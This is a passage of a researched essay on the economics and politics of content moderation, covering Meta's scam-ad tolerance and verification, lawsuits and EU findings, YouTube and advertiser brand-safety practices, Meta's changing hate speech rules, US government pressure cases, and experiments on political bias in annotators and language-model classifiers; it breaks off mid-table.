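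According to Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired, the Chinese government does not interfere when advertisers break the rules at the expense of people abroad. Meta had also wanted to return to China, and had once built a secret system that would have let the government moderate Chinese users' posts directly. But the reporting mentions no request from Beijing for leniency toward Chinese advertisers, and Meta's interest in $18 billion of revenue is enough to explain it.

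### Making a missed scam expensive

Taiwan has shown that a government can change the calculation with fines. In 2024 it required large platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, and its regulators told Meta to expect a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff worked out that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan.

In the threshold formula, the fine raised the cost of missing a scam. Suppose that wrongly rejecting an honest advertiser costs Meta $10,000 in lost business and a missed scam costs $180,000. Meta would then save money by rejecting any advertiser whose probability of fraud was above 10,000 / 190,000, or about 5%. The $10,000 is invented, but the fine could clearly outweigh the revenue from a suspicious advertiser. A threshold that low would also exclude many honest businesses. Checking identities is a better solution because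 it gives Meta new information about doubtful cases.

Meta's tests found that verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, but it had also introduced its own AI system for scanning ads and a portal for public complaints. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the ads more often in other countries, and staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had moved there.

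Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it. In Japan, it tried to make regulation seem unnecessary. Officials there judged Meta by searching its public Ad Library, so staff repeated the officials' likely searches and deleted the scams they found, to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that the ads had disappeared from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. That is true, but anyone relying on those searches would have underestimated how common scams were, because Meta had removed scams from the results.

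### Lawsuits and regulation in 2026

Governments began to sue within weeks of the first article. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, accusing Meta of deliberately profiting from scams, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, citing the revenue guardrails as evidence that Meta blocked its own anti-fraud efforts when they cost too much, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026).

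In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams. It wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). These complaints draw heavily on the Reuters articles, so they do not independently confirm the documents. They could later do so if courts order Meta to hand over its records.

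Private plaintiffs have had little success. In June a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment schemes that had cost people nearly $30 million, ruling that federal securities law barred the claims (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). Meta has also invoked Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. The Consumer Federation of America, which sued in April, disputes that the law covers Meta's conduct (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). If courts accept Meta's view, missing a scam will continue to cost the company little in the United States unless Congress changes the law. In February two senators introduced a bill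 that would require platforms to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers.

The threat is larger in Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta's assessment of the risk, its detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example through verification. It has not published a finding about the 95% rule.

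Meta "firmly" rejected the Commission's findings and pointed to the 159 million ads it had taken down in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. That revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion, far above the $1 billion in penalties that Meta once anticipated.

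Meta has also expanded advertiser verification. In *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), it promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% in March. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But a tenth of Meta's revenue is about $20 billion, more than its disputed estimate of what it earned from ads for all scams and banned goods in 2024. The plan's effect on scams therefore depends heavily on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

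In November, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan said that 50% of advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). The share of revenue from verified advertisers can be higher because the largest advertisers spend far more than the rest. Fraud tends to come from smaller advertisers. A 2022 internal analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

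### Advertising suitability on YouTube

Legitimate advertisers push platforms in the other direction. In early 2017, The Times of London reported that major brands' ads were running on extremist YouTube videos, and many companies suspended their spending. YouTube responded partly by developing classifiers that judge whether a video is suitable for advertising. A video that breaks none of YouTube's rules can still be judged unsuitable, in which case it stays up but earns its creator little or nothing. The creator can ask for a human review, and the reviewers' decisions help train the classifiers.

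The costs here are almost the reverse of those for scams. In an invented example, YouTube loses $5 when it wrongly withholds ads from a harmless video, and an average of $500 in business when it places an ad on an offensive one. The threshold that minimises YouTube's costs is then 5 / 505, or about 1%. This calculation leaves out the creator's losses, which may amount to a month's rent.

In 2019, the YouTubers behind the channels Nerd City, Sealow and YouTube Analyzed tested how YouTube's system treated thousands of words in video titles. Videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title often lost their ads, and the ads returned when the testers substituted words such as "happy". YouTube denied having a list of LGBT terms that triggered the restriction. The findings and the denial could both be true, because a classifier can learn such an association from its training examples without a list.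 The test isolated the effect of the words well, but a title may matter less when the classifier has a full-length video to assess.

In 2021, Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of the news organisation The Markup found that Google's tool for buying YouTube ads blocked advertisers from searching for videos with the phrase "Black Lives Matter" but allowed searches for "All Lives Matter". Ads could still reach racial justice videos by other routes, but the block made it harder for sympathetic companies to support them.

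YouTube's earlier advertising guidelines caused difficulty for war reporting because they listed war and political conflict among the sensitive subjects that could make a video ineligible for ads, even if it showed nothing graphic. A classifier trained under that rule would be working as intended when it cut off the ad income of a reporter who made sober videos about Syria.

### Keyword blocklists

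Advertisers also avoid news about conflicts by using keyword blocklists, which don't require a classifier. An advertiser gives its ad-buying software a list of words, and the software skips any web page containing one of them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some advertisers added words connected with the war. An article about a Ukrainian hospital reopening can lose the same ads as a photograph of bodies, because the software doesn't score pages or consider context.

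Some avoidance is sensible, since an airline would not want its ad beside a report of a missile hitting a passenger plane. But newspapers lose revenue. In another invented example, if a thousand readers normally bring in $10 and a blocked article brings in $3 from the advertisers who remain, a war report with 100,000 readers earns $300 instead of $1,000. Sending a correspondent to the war costs the same either way, so blocklists give publishers a financial reason to cover something else. This can reduce what people learn about a conflict even if no platform removes any coverage.

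### The Omnicom condition

In the United States, the dispute over such avoidance became partisan. Conservatives accused advertisers and their agencies of coordinating to deprive right-wing publishers of revenue in the name of "brand safety". In 2024, Elon Musk's company X sued an industry group that had set standards for where ads should appear, and the group closed within days.

The following year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, attached a condition to the merger of two of the world's largest advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition bars Omnicom from coordinating with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients can still choose where their own ads appear, even on political grounds.

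The FTC's argument is about competition. A few agencies place a large share of all advertising, and a merger makes it easier for the remaining agencies to act together. A publisher they all avoid can't turn to a rival agency, and may have to change its politics to survive. People on the left might also welcome this protection if agencies began to avoid publications that support Palestinians or trade unions.

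Critics answer that the US Constitution protects political boycotts, and that a government should not use its power over a merger to influence where private companies spend money. They also doubt that anyone can separate viewpoint from quality. An ad agency may avoid a site for publishing false health claims, and the site may reply that the agency dislikes its politics. To stay out of trouble, Omnicom might drop useful lists of unreliable sites, much as a platform facing heavy fines removes permitted posts.

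If the condition weakens coordinated pressure from advertisers, platforms will have less commercial reason to restrict offensive political content. That pressure already had limits, since it did not stop Meta from loosening its hate speech rules in January 2025, months before the FTC acted.

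## American politics and Meta's hate speech rules, 2019 to 2026

Meta's January 2025 changes followed years of argument inside the company about whom its hate speech classifiers should protect. In 2019 and 2020, Meta's researchers wanted the models to focus on attacks against minorities, but executives adopted only part of their plan. The company then faced a Democratic administration that wanted it to remove more posts about COVID-19, followed by a Republican one that accused platforms of censorship.

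### One rule for every group

In 2019, Facebook's hate speech rules protected every race and both sexes. Insults such as "White people are stupid" counted as hate speech, as racist slurs did, and the classifiers did not distinguish between the groups targeted. From the middle of that year, Facebook let the classifiers delete hate speech without first sending it to a reviewer, according to the Washington Post article *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020).

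People who describe racism often mention white people, so the classifiers removed many of their posts. Some Black users began writing "wipipo" to avoid detection. In 2019, civil rights auditors hired by Facebook found that the company was wrongly removing posts in which people spoke out about discrimination. Human reviewers could not easily correct such errors because Facebook, to protect privacy, hid the surrounding comments and the author's profile picture from them.

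In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Facebook's automated systems removed three derogatory terms more often than any others: "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker", an insult for white people. They removed slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people less often. An employee posted a chart of these removals internally to criticize the company.

### What Project WoW measured

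By then, a large team had spent two years on a project called WoW, for "worst of the worst". Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described its findings in the Washington Post in November 2021, drawing on internal documents and people who knew about the debate.

In 2019, researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. Of the ten that users considered most harmful, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers also visited white conservatives in Southern states, partly because they expected the company's leaders to object. These conservatives largely agreed with the survey results.

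The classifiers mostly found content other than what users reported as most harmful. According to a document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, although the period covered is unclear. Of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019, 55% targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

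The 90% figure could have arisen even if the classifiers recognised attacks on minorities just as well as insults against men. If users posted 90,000 comments like "men are pigs" and 10,000 vicious attacks on minorities, a classifier that caught half of each would remove 45,000 of the first and 5,000 of the second, so 90% of its removals would concern men. The researchers named the frequency of mild insults as one cause.

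They also found a cause that affected minorities more directly. Facebook had decided not to let the classifiers delete many slurs automatically, because the models could not distinguish an attack from a friendly use within the group the slur refers to. The exception protected Black and gay users who used these words among themselves, but it also left up slurs that other people aimed at them.

Facebook did not share the results with its civil rights auditors. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company had told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. BSR also lacked this data when it reviewed moderation in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Project WoW had broken down samples by target, so Facebook could measure this at least some of the time.

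### What the executives adopted

In December 2019, the team proposed that the classifiers automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other attacks for human review. The team hoped to add more groups after retraining the model.

In February 2020, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy and its most influential Republican, reviewed the proposal with other leaders, and they rejected most of it. According to people familiar with the discussion, they thought it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. For example, it would have ended automatic deletion of comments against Mexicans and women, although both groups were among the targets of the ten worst posts in the survey.

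In a document prepared for Kaplan, staff also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist because they regarded hatred of transgender people as an expression of opinion. Facebook's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said Kaplan had objected only because of the hate speech the system would no longer delete. Stone gave contempt for multiracial people as an example, although the proposal named them as a protected group. It may have covered only the most severe attacks on them. The document does not show how much the likely conservative reaction affected Kaplan's decision.

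The executives did approve one change. In October 2020, engineers told colleagues that contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans were now "low-sensitivity", so the classifiers would no longer delete them automatically. Facebook then deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. The public policy still treated all races alike and prohibited these comments, and users could still report them.

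This change probably reduced wrongful removals of posts about racism, but did not by itself catch more attacks on minorities. Facebook had commercial reasons to do something for Black users, who were among its most active. Internal researchers had warned in 2018 that they were "in danger" of leaving, and advertisers organised a boycott over civil rights in July 2020. It also had a commercial reason to keep one set of rules, because managers often dismissed a policy as an obstacle to growth if they could not apply it worldwide.

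### Equal rules or rules weighted by harm

Supporters of equal rules can argue that a person insulted for being white or male deserves the same protection as anyone else, however powerful other white people or men are. A global company would also struggle to rank groups by vulnerability, since a group that dominates one country may be a persecuted minority in another. Whoever ranks the groups gains power over political speech, and their successor may have very different views.

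Supporters of weighting by harm argue that treating unequal attacks equally leaves some people less safe. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told Dwoskin and colleagues that Facebook had put its thumb on the scale when its algorithm protected white users more than Black users. The threshold formula supports the general idea. Suppose a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm, missing "men are pigs" does 0.25 and missing a comparison of Black people to apes does 4. The best removal thresholds are 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, for the insult and 1 / 5, or 0.2, for the comparison. Any single threshold would remove too many remarks about men, leave up too many of the worst attacks, or both.

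A platform could avoid part of the dispute by weighting the type of attack instead of the target, for example by giving dehumanising comparisons priority over insults. But the harm of a comparison can depend on the history of the group it targets. Even Facebook's supposedly neutral policy gave specific examples, such as comparing Jewish people to rats. The WoW survey is useful evidence of what people find most harmful, but their ratings may reflect their politics and do not measure the harm the posts caused.

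### The Biden administration and COVID-19

In 2021, White House officials pressed Facebook over COVID-19 posts. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), they questioned the company about its policies, pushed it to suppress certain content and sometimes recommended new rules. One official, frustrated that Facebook had not removed a post, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing competition law and platforms' protection from liability under Section 230.

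Some of the contact was cooperative. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, sent platforms examples of misinformation, but the platforms also often asked the agency to check claims for them.

On 26 August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) quotes his complaint that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but acknowledged that Meta had made its own decisions. He also promised to resist future demands, according to AP's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content*. The White House replied that it had "encouraged responsible actions", according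 to apdillon's *Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan*.

Zuckerberg was well placed to know about the pressure, and the officials' own messages support his account. But he wrote ten weeks before an election, to a committee that was critical of Meta, and blaming the government made the company's decisions look better.

### Murthy v. Missouri and the settlement

Two months before the letter, the Supreme Court ruled on a lawsuit by Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users against dozens of federal officials. It held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

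The majority's reasoning offers a good test of whether government pressure caused a removal. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a specific platform about a topic before the platform suppressed the plaintiff's speech on it. Facebook was deleting false claims about COVID-19 cures by January 2020, a year before Joe Biden took office. It began restricting Jill Hines, the plaintiff with the strongest case, before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. The Court found that officials had played a role in some decisions but that platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content".

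Alito (2024), in *Murthy v. Missouri*, dissented with two other justices and quoted the trial judge's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

The plaintiffs also argued that platforms were still enforcing policies they had adopted under pressure. The majority replied that an order against officials would not change this, because the platforms were free to keep the policies. Such an order also would not require anyone to retrain a classifier trained on removals made under pressure.

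*Missouri v. Biden* ended in a settlement in March 2026. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency may not threaten to punish five major platforms for leaving up protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes the text, which also covers threats meant to make companies change their algorithms to reduce a post's reach. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. According to Particle News, the settlement protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes the ban as permanent and does not mention this limit.

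The agreement does not bind the White House, whose staff had sent the angriest messages. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a second case, *Berenson v. Biden*. The Trump administration already agreed with the plaintiffs that the Biden administration had abused its power, so neither settlement tested the evidence.

### The Trump administration's measures

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order against federal censorship. The following month, the FTC (2025) opened an inquiry into technology companies and invited comments from users whom platforms had banned, demonetised or "shadow banned", meaning secretly made less visible. It said that platforms might be violating consumer protection or competition law by using confusing procedures, sometimes with no chance to appeal.

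The complaint about appeals has some merit, as the cases from the war in Gaza show. But the replies, like the complaints that Human Rights Watch collected, could not show how often platforms made mistakes or whether they suspended conservatives unfairly.

The FTC later pressured individual companies. In February 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained to Apple that Apple News had suppressed conservative outlets, Fortune (2026) reported. Peters's *FTC pushes ad agencies into dropping brand safety rules* reports that the agency and eight states also proposed a settlement that would stop large advertising agencies from jointly avoiding platforms such as X over their political views. By August, the FTC was investigating YouTube's moderation and might sue, though it had not accused the company of wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies*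 (2026).

Sperry (2026) argues in *Censorship-by-Proxy* that the administration redirected coercion over speech through the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission rather than abandoning it. *Fake News*, a law paper, argues that an FTC case over the alleged censorship of conservatives would probably fail under the agency's own statute, even without considering constitutional limits.

Pressure from the FTC gives wrongful removals more weight in the threshold formula, whereas pressure from the Biden White House gave more weight to leaving a post up. Pressure to restore posts still replaces the platform's judgement with the government's, although Ferguson's defenders can reply that it allows users more speech. The Trump administration has also sought removals. According to the technology site Techdirt, former Attorney General Pam Bondi got Meta and Apple to take down groups and apps she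 disliked, and a court found in 2026 that such demands violated the First Amendment.

### The changes of 7 January 2025

Meta announced its new approach 13 days before Trump took office. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. He also said the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" (quoted in Grimes, *Meta updates allow users to call LGBT+ people mentally ill*).

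Meta kept proactive detection for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes several other steps to reduce mistakes in the United States:

- Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it improved them.
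- It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate.
- It raised the thresholds for automated removal, and in some cases required more than one layer of review.

Meta did not publish the old or new thresholds or name the classifiers it had switched off. It made an exception for teenagers and would continue to proactively hide content such as bullying from them.

In 2020, Facebook had relied on users to report contemptuous comments about white people and men. Meta now extended that approach to less severe violations in general. User reports are useful evidence, but they depend on somebody seeing a post and objecting to it. If every member of a private group hates immigrants, an attack on them posted there may never reach a reviewer.

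### What the rewritten policy allowed

Meta also renamed its hate speech policy *Hateful Conduct* and applied the new version worldwide. The policy's change log shows that Meta deleted a sentence warning that such speech intimidates people and may promote offline violence. Meta also removed its bans on saying that a group does not exist, declaring hatred or dislike of a group, and describing women as household objects. Users could now argue that women should not hold certain military, police or teaching jobs, or make the same argument about gay people on religious grounds.

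The most disputed sentence in the policy allows allegations of "mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. The policy still prohibits such allegations based on race or religion.

Other effects came from the policy's two-tier structure. The policy protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, which are listed in Tier 1. Meta moved comparisons to filth and allegations of ordinary crimes from Tier 1 to the insults in Tier 2, which does not cover immigrants. A reader who saw that Tier 2 still prohibited insults about dirtiness might not have realised that immigrants had lost this protection.

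The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) reproduced training materials that applied the policy to sample posts. The materials show the fine distinctions that annotators and classifiers had to make.

| Meta allowed | Meta removed |
| --- | --- |
| "Immigrants are all thieves" | "Black people are all drug dealers" |
| "Trans people are mentally ill" | "Lesbians are so stupid" |
| "Black people are more violent than Whites" | "White people are more intelligent than black people" |
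| "Migrants are no better than vomit" | "Muslims make me want to throw up" |

The materials also allowed "Japanese are all Yakuza", a reference to organised criminals, although Meta's public policy prohibits allegations of criminality based on national origin. Another example was a slur for transgender people beneath a photograph of a 17-year-old girl, which Stone later said Meta had marked as allowed by mistake. An annotator who followed that example would have mislabelled similar posts.

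As with the Ukraine exemption, the existing classifiers would still have reflected the old policy at first. Switching off a model or raising its threshold would reduce this problem faster than relabelling its training data.

Kaplan, whom Meta had recently promoted to lead global policy, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. The free speech group FIRE welcomed the changes, which closely matched its recommendations. *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (Inserra, 2025) praised Meta for loosening restrictions on important social debates and trying to make fewer mistakes. The EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta had admitted errors in its automated moderation, but hoped the looser limits would apply beyond a few contested American topics.

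Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies moderation, told The Intercept that the changes pandered to one party. She called it "a farce and a lie" to present the new rules as more neutral than the old ones. Some of the changes are neutral, since "I don't care for white people" is now as acceptable as the same remark about anyone else. But the 2025 exception for allegations of mental illness singled out gay and transgender people for less protection, even though executives in 2020 had reportedly resisted a system that favoured some groups over others.

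Zuckerberg's reference to the elections is good evidence that politics affected the timing of the changes, and the policy's wording shows that political debate affected its content. But Trump's order and the FTC inquiry came after 7 January, so they cannot have caused the changes. Meta may still have acted partly in anticipation of what the new administration would want.

### Mistakes and prevalence

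Meta estimated that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that 10% to 20% of these removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

A platform can make fewer mistakes without making better decisions, simply by removing fewer posts. If 15% of removals are wrong, a platform that cuts removals from a million to 500,000 also cuts its mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000. The digital rights group SMEX called the decline in mistakes a by-product of reduced enforcement. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta's systems were searching less and its rules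 prohibited less, but the total doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave the latest. The table compares these figures with prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often users see content that breaks its rules.

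| Period | Precision | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 80–90%, a rough estimate | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Not published | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Not published | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

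Precision seems to have improved, though the estimate for 2024 left out large spam attacks and may not be comparable. Higher thresholds could explain the improvement even if the classifiers were no better. Even with precision above 90%, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful actions on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is about 570,000 a day across the two platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives late in 2025.

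The prevalence of violent and graphic content roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. Meta partly attributed the first increase to its work to reduce mistakes, and the latest to world events. Between those increases, it changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples, which made prevalence appear higher. It also planned to start using AI in the measurements in 2026, so comparisons across the whole period are unreliable.

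Meta reported steady prevalence for most other categories, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the rewritten hate speech rules, because prevalence counts only views of posts that break the rules. If 10,000 users saw a post calling transgender people mentally ill in 2024, those views could count towards prevalence. In 2025 the same post broke no rule, so prevalence could stay level or even fall while users saw more of these posts.

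Outside assessments have had to rely heavily on Meta's own data. Social Media Today reported that proactive detection of hateful conduct fell by 7% in early 2025. It later found a further significant decline, and a 20% fall in proactive detection of bullying. These figures show that Meta relied more on user reports. To learn how the change affected users, independent researchers would need to sample the posts people saw before and after it, and label them all under the same policy.

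### The Oversight Board and the policy in late 2026

In April 2025, the Oversight Board published its first decisions that discussed the changes. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily" and for not saying whether it had assessed their effects on human rights. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, and the Board worried that less automated detection could be especially harmful in countries at war or in crisis.

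The Board did not want Meta to restore all its old restrictions. It upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos that challenged transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports, because the majority saw them as part of a public debate and thought them unlikely to incite violence. But it ordered Meta to remove three posts that encouraged violence against Muslims and immigrants during the 2024 British riots. Meta had left all three up before it loosened its rules, so the changes did not cause those errors.

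The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new policy affected LGBTQ people and immigrants and give an update every six months. It also asked Meta to stop using the word "transgenderism", according to All Global News' *Meta Oversight Board Requests Details on New Hate Speech Policies*. In late November 2026, Meta's policy still contained both the word and the exception for allegations of mental illness.

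## Experiments on the politics of annotators and language models

Meta's records show that politics affected its written rules, but they seldom show how much this affected a classifier, because the company usually changed several things at once. Researchers can isolate the effect by having annotators with different beliefs label the same posts, or by changing the political slant of a model's training text or instructions. Most of this work uses English hate speech and models that anyone can download.

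### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing that attacked no group, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about their politics, views on free speech and beliefs about race.

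Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Conservatives found swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did. A company that hired only conservative annotators might therefore get a classifier that missed more racism but removed more swearing.

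A second study was closer to commercial labelling, with 173 annotators and six ratings for each of 571 posts, and found weaker relationships. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, which could teach a classifier to treat the dialect as abuse.

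This evidence is the oldest and the weakest at establishing cause. Researchers can't assign political beliefs at random, and conservatives and liberals differ in age, religion and where they live as well. The participants also gave their own opinions, whereas a platform's annotators apply a labelling policy.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether scores from Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity service, matched some annotators' ratings better than others'. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance. This result is a reason to test such products, but it is too little evidence to say whose views Perspective had learned.

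### Left- and right-leaning training text

Training text is easier to experiment on than people. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They first filtered out posts that looked hateful. They then used the same labelled examples to train every copy to detect hate speech. Only the partisan text differed, so it must have caused any consistent difference between the copies.

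The copies were almost equally accurate overall, at 88.3% to 88.8% when hateful and harmless posts counted equally, but their results for individual targets differed more.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
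| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning copies were better at detecting attacks against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning copies were slightly better at detecting attacks against white people. The results for men show no clear left-right pattern, because right-leaning news produced the best copy and right-leaning Reddit produced the worst. Most gaps are one or two points. Repeated runs of the same copy varied by a few tenths of a point overall and would vary more for a single group, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

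Politics had a larger effect on the detection of false news. The left-leaning copies were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more false claims from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning copies did the opposite. None of the training text was overtly hateful, so a company could not prevent this effect just by filtering out abuse.

Developers can also shift the political leaning of models much larger than RoBERTa for little money. *Danger in the Machine* (2023), David Rozado's paper for the conservative Manhattan Institute, describes training a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on 578 hand-picked right-leaning answers, plus machine-made rewordings of the questions. The computing cost less than $300, and the model then gave consistently right-leaning answers to political questionnaires. Rozado did not test whether the training also changed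 how the model moderated content.

### Personas in the instruction

Later researchers have mostly changed the model's instructions instead, which requires no training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models a short description of an imaginary person, or persona, to adopt before judging a post.

The researchers began with 200,000 machine-written personas. Six models answered the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers selected 400 personas with extreme answers, 100 from each quarter of the compass. They also separately selected 200 from the far left of the economic scale and 200 from the far right.

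Three of the models handled only text: Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. They judged 10,000 posts from a hate speech collection and 688 abusive Reddit posts about political groups. The other three models, which also handled images, judged 458 memes.

The personas barely changed the text models' accuracy on ordinary hate speech. Qwen2.5 scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one, and the larger Llama went from 78.0% to 78.3%. The image models mostly lost about a percentage point, though the smallest Qwen model fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

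The personas' politics changed how often the models flagged posts as hateful more than it changed their accuracy. With authoritarian right-wing personas, the larger Llama flagged 31.5% of the 10,000 posts, and 51.1% of those flags were correct. With libertarian left-wing personas, it flagged 36.7%, and 49.5% were correct. The left-wing personas therefore caught about 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These changes largely cancel out in the accuracy score, which differed by only one percentage point.

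Personas also agreed more with those that shared their ideology. Civelli and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On ordinary hate speech, pairs of the larger Llama's personas had an average kappa of 0.88 if they came from the same quarter of the political compass and 0.84 if they came from different quarters. On posts about political groups, both averages were lower, at 0.58 and 0.41, and the gap between them was wider.

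The posts about political groups also showed a partisan pattern. The table gives the share of these posts that the larger Llama model flagged. Human annotators had labelled all of them as hateful, so a lower share means the model missed more.

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
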